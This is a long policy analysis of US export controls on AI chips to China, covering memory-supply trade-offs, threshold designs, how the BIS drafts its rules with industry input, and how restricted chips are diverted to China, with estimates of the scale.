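An H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia's newer B200 contains eight of the same type. If memory makers cannot increase their output, then:

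**B200s delayed = H200s made for China × 6 ÷ 8**

Making 100,000 H200s could therefore delay 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's, so the United States would forgo about 1.7 times as much computing speed as China gained.

The Institute for Progress describes these figures as a maximum because they assume that memory supply is fixed and that Nvidia would put every memory stack it saved into B200s. The same study found good evidence that making new H200s takes capacity from American buyers. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s between early January and early March 2026, then reportedly stopped and switched the capacity to its next generation of chips.

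The evidence is much weaker for H200s that Nvidia already had in stock. It had about 700,000 in late 2025, when few customers were buying them. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025. But Chinese buyers were reportedly offered H200s for $27,000, compared with $30,000 to $34,000 on the open market in the United States, and some American companies might have wanted them at the lower price.

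By the same formula, the 250,000 new H200s used enough memory for up to 187,500 B200s. Some American buyers may therefore have waited longer for their chips while many of the H200s were stuck in Hong Kong.

But this argument is about factories, so it applies to any chip that uses scarce parts, whether the chip is better at training or inference. It hardly applies to Nvidia's Groq LPU, which has no high-bandwidth memory and comes from a Samsung factory.

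### Keeping Chinese developers on American technology

The best-known argument for selling is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips will keep needing them, because they write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. According to the technology news site Wccftech, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saw the H20 as a way to counter Huawei. He also hinted at a separate reason for allowing its sale, which was that it was part of the trade negotiations with China.

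Jensen Huang made a similar case for Nvidia in April 2026, when he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) accepts that CUDA gives developers a reason to stay with Nvidia, but compares selling chips to selling generators. After the sale, a generator's maker has no control over it and can't cut off the customer as a power company could. The owner can also buy a different brand next time. CNAS points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started on Nvidia's chips and moved most of their work to other chips, though no government told them to.

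Those examples are limited evidence, because both companies could switch to good chips designed by Google or Amazon. Chinese developers have had a harder time. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and failed because of persistent technical problems. This supports both sides, because it suggests that Nvidia's customers find it hard to switch and that withholding Nvidia's chips does real damage.

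Companies that sell chips can also pass on skills to their buyers. In a January 2026 letter reported by the trade publication MeriTalk, Moolenaar said that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that this had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s. He also said that the Chinese army uses DeepSeek's model.

The main problem with the argument now is that Beijing does not want its companies to depend on Nvidia. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) concluded in June that American companies would no longer dominate China's chip market, because Chinese authorities were blocking purchases that Washington had approved. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, calls the idea of keeping Beijing dependent on American chips a "reassuring story".

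Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that Chinese companies turned to Huawei because the controls meant they could no longer count on American suppliers. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

This is probably partly true, but the controls cannot be the whole explanation. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* lists the Chinese government's large investment funds for semiconductors. The first dates from 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules, so Beijing already wanted its own chip industry when it could still buy Nvidia's best products.

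Nvidia has become more cautious since Huang resigned in November 2026. Technopolis News reports that the company has set up a board committee on national security policy and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

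### Revenue, and Chinese rivals

ITIF argues that designing new chips costs so much that American companies need customers all over the world to pay for it. The H20 ban alone was expected to cost Nvidia $5.5 billion. ITIF also complains that the government punished Nvidia for a product designed to comply with the rules.

IFP replies that Nvidia could sell every chip it can make, so a lost Chinese order frees capacity for other customers. The figures support this. The disputed H20 order was worth $16 billion, about 3% of the $500 billion backlog that Nvidia expected in October 2025 for its two newest generations of chips. By March 2026 Huang was forecasting at least $1 trillion of sales through 2027.

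That answer depends on AI chips being in short supply. If demand fell, losing Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia's sales much more and could reduce its research spending. ITIF's complaint about fairness is also reasonable, but it is mainly about changing the rules without notice. Nvidia could not reuse much of the stock it had made for China, so a limit announced before it designed the H20 would have cost it far less.

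ITIF also expects Chinese suppliers to fill any gap that American ones leave. White House officials reportedly reasoned similarly about the H200, having found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) replied in December that Huawei's system needed more than five times as many chips to match Nvidia's, and that what mattered was China's total computing power.

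This part of the dispute depends on how many chips Huawei can make. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced chips that year, a small fraction of the H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. Even if its chips are good, Huawei cannot fill the gap at that volume. It may do so later, and orders from customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will help it increase production.

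Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that a policy based on hardware no longer suits AI. But IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were.

ITIF overstates its case in places. It describes the H20's specifications as comparable to the H100's, although the H20 has 85% less computing speed. If the chips were comparable, that would be a reason to control the H20. Castro is more careful. He grants that controls have delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse technology, but thinks they will eventually produce a stronger competitor.

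Most participants have something to gain. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and ITIF's supporters include corporations. Anthropic, whose *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) backed the H20 ban, competes with Chinese developers and needs chips from the same factories.

### The cost to ordinary users

Far more people run models than train them. A control on training chips mainly affects a few dozen companies, but one on inference chips affects hospitals, schools, online shops and the people who use them. It is harder to explain how such ordinary uses threaten American security. ITIF supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but objects to closing the whole market to do it.

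The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that nobody can separate civilian from military users in China. It cites research by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on companies that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military. Nearly three-quarters of them were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Chinese law also requires companies to help the security services when asked.

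That shows that a civilian buyer may serve the military, but it doesn't show that most of the buyer's chips are used that way. Better data won't settle how much harmless use the United States should block to stop some harmful use, because that is a question of values.

### What better data could settle

Several other premises are empirical. Nobody outside the companies knows how Chinese buyers divide their H20s between training and inference, or how much of either use serves the military. It is easier to find out whether sales to China delay American orders, because BIS could ask Nvidia for its order book, prices and delivery times, and ask TSMC and the memory makers what they would have produced instead. The Institute for Progress has drawn up a list of such questions for officials who review licences.

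The volume of sales also matters, and it can change quickly. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 shipments to China had been "trivial", but he left open the possibility of further sales (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) that small sales are not safe.

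By late October, Nvidia had sold China about 80,000 more licensed chips, a fifth of what CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce in all of 2026. Kessler's description may have been accurate in July, but it was out of date within months.

### Four ways to write the control

Even someone who accepts the case for control has to decide what the rule should measure. The table compares four designs.

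| Design | What it would catch | What it would miss | Ordinary products at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on memory bandwidth | The H20 and similar chips | The LPU's built-in memory; groups of smaller chips | Fast gaming cards, if the limit is low |
| Joint test of speed and bandwidth | The H20, and chips specialised for either job if one high score is enough | Chips cut back on one measure, if both scores must be high | Few, if it covers only data-centre chips |
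| Limit on total quantity | Large purchases of weaker chips | Smuggled chips; who uses the permitted ones | Any chip that counts towards the limit |
| Control on use | Large clusters and known military users, whatever the chip | Hidden users and small clusters | University supercomputers; large gaming services |

IFP proposed two ways to control memory. BIS could add bandwidth to its existing thresholds, or restrict AI chips for data centres that come packaged with the high-bandwidth memory it already controls as a separate part. The second is simpler because BIS has already defined the memory. It would exempt gaming cards, which use a different type of memory, but for the same reason it would not cover the graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered by the million. It could also restrict server processors with fast memory for scientific work, unless BIS defined "AI chip" carefully.

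A bandwidth threshold has to be higher than the bandwidth of ordinary products but lower than the H20's 4,000 GB/s. The government's 2025 letter to Intel reportedly set it at 1,400 GB/s. That is low enough to affect gamers, because Nvidia's RTX 5090 D, a gaming card for China, has 1,792 GB/s. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version with 1,344 GB/s.

Three of those newer cards have slightly more bandwidth than one H20, although they have less memory and much slower connections. A limit of 2,000 GB/s would have exempted every gaming card then on sale and still covered the H20. It might not exempt the next generation, since the bandwidth of Nvidia's best gaming card rose by nearly 80% between 2022 and 2025.

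The effect of a joint test depends heavily on whether a chip needs a licence for reaching both limits or either one. If BIS controlled chips with both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a bandwidth of at least 2,000 GB/s, the H20 would need a licence, but slow chips with fast memory, such as some used in network equipment, would not. Nvidia could then avoid the licence requirement by cutting the H20's TPP from 2,368 to 1,599 without changing its memory. The new chip would take seven seconds to process a 10,000-token prompt instead of 4.7, but it would then write a single answer as fast as the H20 does.

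A rule that applies when a chip exceeds either limit is harder to avoid, because the designer has to reduce both speed and bandwidth. It would also cover a larger number of ordinary products, so BIS would need to restrict the bandwidth limit to chips designed or marketed for data centres. For a chip like the H20, this looks like the best of the four designs. It would still miss the LPU unless BIS counted memory built into the processor.

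Neither kind of threshold stops a company from buying more chips. Moolenaar warned in August 2025 of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed capping China's total computing power, including chips made in China, at 10% of America's. He also proposed limits on each chip's TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

China would already have been over the 10% ceiling in early 2025, according to estimates that CNAS used. They put 74.4% of the world's AI computing power in the United States and 11.5% in other countries apart from China. That leaves about 14% for China, or 19% of the American total. Officials would have had to refuse every sale until the American total nearly doubled. That would take about seven months if the American total tripled every year and China's didn't grow.

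A ceiling meant to limit inference would have to count memory bandwidth as well as TPP. If BIS counted only the chips' combined TPP, a Chinese buyer could get 5.6 times as much bandwidth from the same allowance by choosing H20s over H200s. Once China reached the ceiling, all further buyers would be refused chips, including hospitals, while a military contractor that had bought early would keep its chips.

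Controls on use target the harm most directly. The supercomputer rule already covers chips as weak as the H20, and Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies as an end-use control. But CNAS considers it virtually impossible to stop a banned user in China from reaching permitted chips over a network. The seller would have to rely on companies such as Alibaba to screen and report their customers, even against the Communist Party's wishes.

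A rule based on cluster size can also catch harmless clusters. A Chinese cloud-gaming company that put about 1,900 RTX 5090 Ds in one hall would have a combined speed of 200 petaflops in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The regulations could count that as a supercomputer if BIS treated the linked servers as a single system.

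## Who drafts the rules, and how far do they depend on the chip industry?

BIS publishes the chip rules, but other departments, the White House, allied governments and the chip companies influence them. BIS needs the companies' help because they know things about their products that officials can't easily find out. But the companies lose sales when a rule is strict, so officials have to decide how much of what the companies tell them to believe.

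### From idea to publication

BIS staff normally draft changes to the export regulations and send them to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The White House also reviews the draft through the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy across the government, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks major regulations from every agency. BIS then sends the final text to the Federal Register. For most chip rules, it asks for comments only then.

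*Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) is a discussion of the December 2024 rule in the newsletter ChinaTalk. One guest, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS, said that the agencies, American industry and allied governments had bargained over the rule. He thought this explained why it ran to more than 200 pages and why updates took a full year.

His explanation fits some rules better than others. Japan and the Netherlands make many of the machines used in chip factories, so the United States wanted their agreement before restricting those machines. But American companies design nearly all the chips that the TPP thresholds were written to cover, so the need for allies' agreement can't explain much of the 11 months BIS took to restrict the A800 and H800.

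The November 2026 rule on remote access took even longer. BIS had asked for ideas on the subject in October 2023. In August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported that a small group had recently been working on a rule. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, filed it for public inspection the next day and published it on 19 November, when it took effect.

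### Why the Treasury wrote the latest rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. The Treasury's role is odd, because it is not one of the departments that review chip licences alongside BIS. BIS gave no reason for the Treasury's involvement in the announcement.

The rule came out during a dispute inside the cabinet. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, cited six unnamed sources who said that President Trump had approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, August and early November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled each time. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had reportedly resisted too. A Commerce spokesperson denied a reported confrontation between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and did not immediately comment on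 the rest of the story.

Bessent then complained publicly that the Treasury and three other departments or offices had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, on the Entity List. But "Commerce has the pen", he said (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). BIS announced the remote-access rule two days later.

President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

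Most likely, the White House lost patience with the Commerce Department and gave the job to officials who wanted the rule. Commerce may also have used the unusual credit to tell companies, or Beijing, that the rule was not its idea. Both explanations are guesses. The cabinet dispute was mainly about one company's place on the Entity List, which is a separate measure.

Commerce staff were probably involved as well. Shortly before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the department was finishing the text. The published rule refers technical questions to a BIS director and lists no Treasury contact.

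Bessent has continued to speak for the policy, saying in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". If the Treasury keeps this role, chip companies may lose some of the influence they had through Commerce, but the people drafting the rules may know less about chips.

### What officials have to find out

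To write a threshold that lasts, drafters need to know what chip makers plan to sell next. Companies announce some of their plans, but they decide on a chip's design long before they publish its specifications.

Drafters also need to know which specifications a company can change cheaply. Nvidia could slow a chip's links to other chips or disable part of its processor without designing a new chip, which is why its products for China appeared so soon after each rule.

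A third unknown is the yield of Chinese chip factories, meaning the share of their chips that are usable. BIS needs this figure to judge how much an American chip would add to China's supply, but factories rarely publish it.

The 2022 rule was partly meant to keep Chinese factories from making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. (These figures label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller means more advanced.) In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. CSIS explains that SMIC made it with older machines by printing each complex pattern in several simpler steps.

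TSMC had made early 7-nanometre chips the same way, so engineers in the industry knew the method worked. Predicting SMIC's yields would have been much harder for anyone outside the company.

Drafters also need to understand how customers use the products. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis defended the month's delay before the December 2024 memory controls took effect. Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E, the older memory that Samsung was selling to China, so Samsung could not easily sell its stock elsewhere. Chinese buyers used the delay to stockpile, so it may not have been wise, but an official who knew only the memory's specifications would have missed Samsung's problem.

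### How the information reaches BIS

BIS has standing technical advisory committees, whose members come from government and from companies that make or use controlled products. BIS says it consulted them before the October 2022 rule and worked with them extensively afterwards. One of them, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, helped write the definition of TPP after companies complained that nobody had defined an "operation".

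Parts of these meetings are closed to the public. BIS told a commenter that it tries to explain the history and aims of its controls to the committees, particularly in closed sessions. That probably leads to better advice, but it also means the members know more about BIS's concerns than their competitors do.

Anyone can send a public comment. The 43 comments on the 2022 rule raised 78 topics, and several led to changes:

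- **Notice:** Companies asked for more time to prepare. BIS rejected a six-month delay but gave most of the 2023 rule a 30-day one.
- **Scope:** Commenters said the rule was too broad and complex. BIS replaced a catch-all control on products containing advanced chips with additions to nine specific entries in its list.
- **Errors:** A commenter pointed out a control that BIS had never meant to impose, and BIS removed it.

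BIS also rejected some requests. One commenter wanted it to exempt computers that contained only one controlled chip, unless someone had put the chip there to avoid the licence requirement. BIS refused because companies might evade the rule by shipping chips inside larger products. Another argued that companies' own compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. BIS replied that those programmes are for complying with the rules as written and can't replace them.

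Companies can mark parts of their comments as confidential, as they could again for the November 2026 rule. This lets them give BIS sales figures or product plans that they would not publish, but nobody outside the government can check this information.

Companies also try to influence the rules through politicians. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that it would damage American industry. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, could take his case to the President. Caputo and Curi wrote that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on the United States.

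BIS learns from licence applications what companies want to sell and to whom. By law, it must normally keep this information confidential unless releasing it would be in the national interest, although some congressional committees can obtain it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of licensing figures in 2026 therefore gave outsiders a rare chance to check official claims.

Independent analysts are another source of information. SemiAnalysis had reported on two neighbouring SMIC factories, one restricted and the other not, joined by a bridge that could carry unfinished chips between them. In December 2024 BIS warned exporters about factories with such physical connections. The report may have prompted the warning, or BIS may have already known. Patel thought the new wording still didn't fully solve the problem.

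Think tanks can also bring specialists together. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes a working group run by the Institute for Security and Technology. Its members noted that if a customer could split a job across ten groups of rented chips, the limit on each group might have to be a tenth as high to catch the job.

Nine months later, BIS set its data-centre threshold at roughly a fortieth of the computing power needed to finish a 10²⁶-operation training run in three months. It is unclear whether the group's work influenced that figure.

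### The link-speed mistake

The clearest case of BIS lacking the knowledge it needed is the link-speed limit in the 2022 rule, which Nvidia avoided by giving the A800 and H800 slower links. CSIS argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed and failed to see how easily companies could get around the limit.

BIS probably included link speed partly to spare gaming cards, some of which calculate quickly but lack fast links. It needed to know how much slower training becomes when links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by having chips keep calculating while data is on its way. BIS did not conclude until a year later that the slowdown was small.

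Nvidia's engineers were in a good position to know this in 2022. But Nvidia had good reason to keep quiet, because a limit it could avoid cheaply would hurt its sales less than one it could not. There is no public evidence that it misled BIS. BIS says it consulted its advisory committees before issuing the rule, so either nobody raised the problem or BIS was warned and did not act.

The government could also have looked for the answer itself. The Energy Department's Perlmutter supercomputer has had more than 6,000 A100s since 2021. Its staff could have trained a model at full link speed, then slowed the links and trained it again. This would have shown whether a modest cut in link speed did much harm on A100s, though it would not have settled how the faster H100 would perform.

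BIS could also have covered the H800 without better information, by requiring a licence for any chip over the limit on computing speed, regardless of how fast it exchanged data with other chips. That rule would have caught some gaming cards, but BIS could have exempted them.

CSIS adds that manufacturers could have understated their link speeds or sold chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could raise later, but it gives no example of either. Nvidia did not need such tricks, because it openly sold chips with slower links.

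Memory chips provide better evidence of the problem. According to Patel, the 2022 rule restricted factories making memory at 18 nanometres or below, and the Chinese company CXMT responded by renaming its 17-nanometre process "18.5". BIS later added physical measurements, including the size of a memory cell, which are harder to relabel. Since January 2026, BIS has also required laboratory tests for H200 exports, which reduce the same risk for finished chips.

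### What reliance on industry costs

Chip companies and their suppliers have a lot of money at stake when they advise the government. China's share of sales at the major makers of chip-manufacturing equipment rose from about 30% to nearly half after the 2022 rule, according to Patel. He attributed this partly to loopholes that lobbyists had protected.

He pointed to CXMT, which the December 2024 rule did not add to the Entity List. CXMT was the largest Chinese customer of Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, and had a subsidiary about a year away from making high-bandwidth memory. BIS was therefore cutting off foreign supplies of this memory while leaving off the list a Chinese company likely to replace them.

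Patel inferred the lobbying from the decision to spare CXMT, which looks like a favour to industry. But officials may have spared CXMT for diplomatic reasons, or because they thought the other restrictions on its equipment were enough. The participants also spoke on the day the rule came out, and Welch and Schneider warned that their views were provisional.

Long consultations also give buyers early notice of controls. Allen estimated that Chinese companies had bought three to five years' worth of chip-making equipment in advance. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, reported that its Chinese customers were receiving machines faster than they could install them. Consulting a small committee in private would reduce this problem, but would give the companies on the committee even more influence.

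Large companies can benefit from the details of a rule even when they oppose its purpose. One commenter told BIS that small and medium-sized companies would struggle to understand the 2022 rule and might give up legal sales to be safe. Nvidia can afford specialist lawyers, so complexity hurts it less than it hurts smaller companies.

Some exemptions also benefit established companies. The easier review for H200-class chips applies only to products already on sale in January 2026, which helps Nvidia and AMD but not a start-up with a newer chip. The November 2026 rule requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but largely exempts companies with American headquarters if someone reports the transactions. This exemption suits the big American cloud providers. Both provisions have plausible security reasons, so they are not evidence that any company wrote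 them.

Personal access is harder to judge. Catalini and Rugaber report in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT* that Lutnick came under scrutiny over his reportedly close relationship with Huang. They also quote a person familiar with BIS's investigation of Megaspeed who denied that Nvidia had intervened in it. Trump said Lutnick wanted to protect relations with China, which could explain the delays without any favour to Nvidia.

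The relationship would be a problem even if Lutnick did nothing improper, because Nvidia's competitors and people who want stricter controls have no reason to trust a decision by an official who seems close to the company it affects.

### What happens without industry's help

Companies reply that rules written without their input don't work as intended. One commenter told BIS in 2022 that the government does not fully understand commercial supply chains, technology and economics. Another said BIS had not seemed ready to answer questions about its own rule.

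For example, the 2022 rule accidentally placed a national-security control on technology for computers containing the restricted chips. Companies needed authorisation to share that technology with anyone in any foreign country except Canada, and could also need it for foreign employees in the United States. BIS agreed that it had not intended this, but the control stayed in the regulations for about a year, until BIS removed it in 2023.

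This was a legal drafting error that a careful reader inside the government could have caught. The undefined "operation" is a stronger argument for consultation, because BIS needed engineers to tell it how the industry measures a chip's speed. Companies are useful advisers on such measurements, but less reliable on how powerful a chip the government should let them sell.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes some of the changes in the November 2026 rule as unexpected and likely to have major effects on many industries. If the comments due by January 2027 reveal a series of mistakes in it, companies will have a stronger case for being consulted earlier.

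### Technical staff at BIS

Little public information is available about how many people at BIS can assess a chip design. The 2023 rule referred questions to the director of BIS's Information Technology Controls Division. The technical contact for the November 2026 rule was the director of a BIS division for AI, computers and telecommunications. BIS evidently has staff assigned to the subject, but the division names don't show how many engineers it has or how much they know.

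One of Allen's remarks suggests that the officials who review licences have limited means of checking what they are told. Allen said that when a lawyer for a Chinese factory swears that it does not make advanced chips, the officials can dismiss the claim if the factory is on the Entity List. If it isn't listed, they would need other evidence of what the factory does.

Poor management may make it harder to use the expertise BIS already has. Some former officials used words such as "chaos" and "micromanaging" to describe the Commerce Department under Lutnick, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They also criticized its response to evidence of smuggling, so their complaints are not direct evidence of a shortage of engineers.

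Tang and Tran ask whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to support enforcement, because the rules increasingly depend on detailed and timely information. Those agencies might learn more than BIS can about a Chinese factory's yields or a buyer's links to the army, but they are less obviously suited to working out how a change in memory bandwidth affects a language model.

The government already has laboratories for that. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended using a network of federally funded research centres as a shared source of technical advice on export controls. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, is one such centre.

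Laboratories like this could test proposed limits on real chips before BIS publishes them, and would not lose sales if the limits were strict. Officials would still have to ask Nvidia what it plans to release in two years, but they would be better able to judge the answer.

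## How do restricted chips still reach China?

Most restricted chips that reach China seem to pass through another country first. A trader or data-centre company buys them, apparently for its own use, and they end up with a Chinese buyer. Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad, and Huawei has obtained processors from a Taiwanese factory that was not supposed to supply it. Nobody has a reliable count, but SemiAnalysis estimated in late 2026 that the restricted chips in China would draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, which implies roughly a million chips.

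### Resale through other countries

Diversion usually begins with a sale that looks legal. The exporter checks the buyer and collects a statement about where the chips will go, but after delivery it normally can't tell where they are. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on verifying a chip's user after the sale and detecting diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

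Court cases give the most detailed evidence. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and alleged that 400 A100s had reached China. The next month, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, it charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth had gone on to China within weeks.

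The Texas case would involve about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. We know from prosecutions that smuggling happens, but we can learn little from them about its total size because they cover only the people investigators caught.

To stop such resale, BIS now requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. Because smugglers can move to a sixth country, the rule allows the Commerce Secretary to add more countries.

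The new licences may miss part of the problem. In *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) believe the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States, but they give no public figures. If they are right, many diverted chips pass through the only country where American officials can inspect shipments without asking permission.

### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies

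Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule included this requirement in its worldwide licensing scheme for the most powerful chips. When BIS announced four months later that it would not enforce the scheme, it did not mention Chinese subsidiaries. Exporters could therefore question whether they still needed a licence to supply, for example, Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia.

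BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the requirement had applied throughout because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance came after an anonymous paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington, according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026).

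Officials disagreed about whether the gap had ever existed. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some thought sales to these subsidiaries had been legal until that Sunday. A BIS official told her that any such sale without a licence would have been illegal.

BIS has the better argument on the text, because it had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements, and this requirement already existed. Some companies had also kept applying for licences to ship chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, according to Hawkins. But an exporter that took the other view could point to a year of silence from BIS, which would make a prosecution difficult. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an "ambiguity", which seems fair.

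The anonymous paper also claimed, without offering evidence, that BIS had confirmed the gap to a company in writing. The BIS official denied the claim. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written message, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

Nvidia could not have used the gap for its own shipments, because separate controls cover its and AMD's sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The gap mattered for the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, which is how most customers buy them. An Nvidia spokesperson called the gap a "social media story" and said Nvidia's partners had always acted as though it did not exist.

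According to Quartz (2026), a source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had passed through the loophole. Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether any had. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) suggested that the loophole could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but American and Malaysian companies were also building data centres there.

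### Affiliates of listed companies

A company on the Entity List could buy restricted goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. In September 2025 BIS issued a separate rule that automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, so it would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another.

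BIS suspended this "Affiliates Rule" from 10 November 2025 as part of the trade truce with China. In its Federal Register notice (2025), BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by 245 over a year. That is few for a rule covering so many possible buyers, so BIS may have expected most exporters to give up such sales rather than apply.

The rule was due to return in November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed it again, to 10 January 2027. China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations by two months and linked the decision to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The timing therefore seems to depend on the negotiations rather than on how much evasion BIS has found.

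The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, such as parts for chip-making machines. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced AI chips whether or not its parent is on the Entity List.

### Chips made for Chinese designers

Chinese companies can also design their own AI chips and look for a foundry to produce them, meaning a factory that makes chips for other companies. US rules bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. But in a case that came to light in 2024, TSMC made millions of processors for another company, which gave them to Huawei, according to Hawkins.

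A foundry can examine a design, but it is harder to find out who will receive the finished chips. In January 2025 BIS therefore told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip. They could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved list, for example, or if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The H100 has 80 billion.)

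The dispute about subsidiaries also applies to this rule. Saif Khan, who worked on the rule in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified it by not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. A foundry might have to presume that a chip was restricted, but that would make little difference if it could supply restricted chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch without a licence. The BIS official also denied that this gap existed, and nobody has produced evidence that TSMC or Samsung used it.

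In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster notes that the change depends on where the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order through a company abroad, but it will also create extra work for designers of harmless chips in the affected countries.

### Estimates of the scale

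In one of the earlier estimates, CNAS concluded in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS relied heavily on press investigations and other reported cases. A month later, the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

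SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is much larger and appears to be a running total. The firm compares the number of chips shipped with the number it can find in data centres outside China, and has consistently found too few data centres to hold them all. An H100 and its share of the server draw up to about 1.3 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power a little over a million H100s, or fewer of the newer chips.

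This method subtracts one very large number from another, so a small error in either can produce a large error in the result. Some of the missing chips could be in warehouses or unannounced data centres. SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources and sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of the calculation.

Its other estimate, at least about $11 billion in 2026, comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where each exported server is going, while China records where each imported server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore counted by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia and by China as an import from Taiwan. Nanos and colleagues found that the value of servers China reported importing from Taiwan was 75 times the value Taiwan reported exporting to China.

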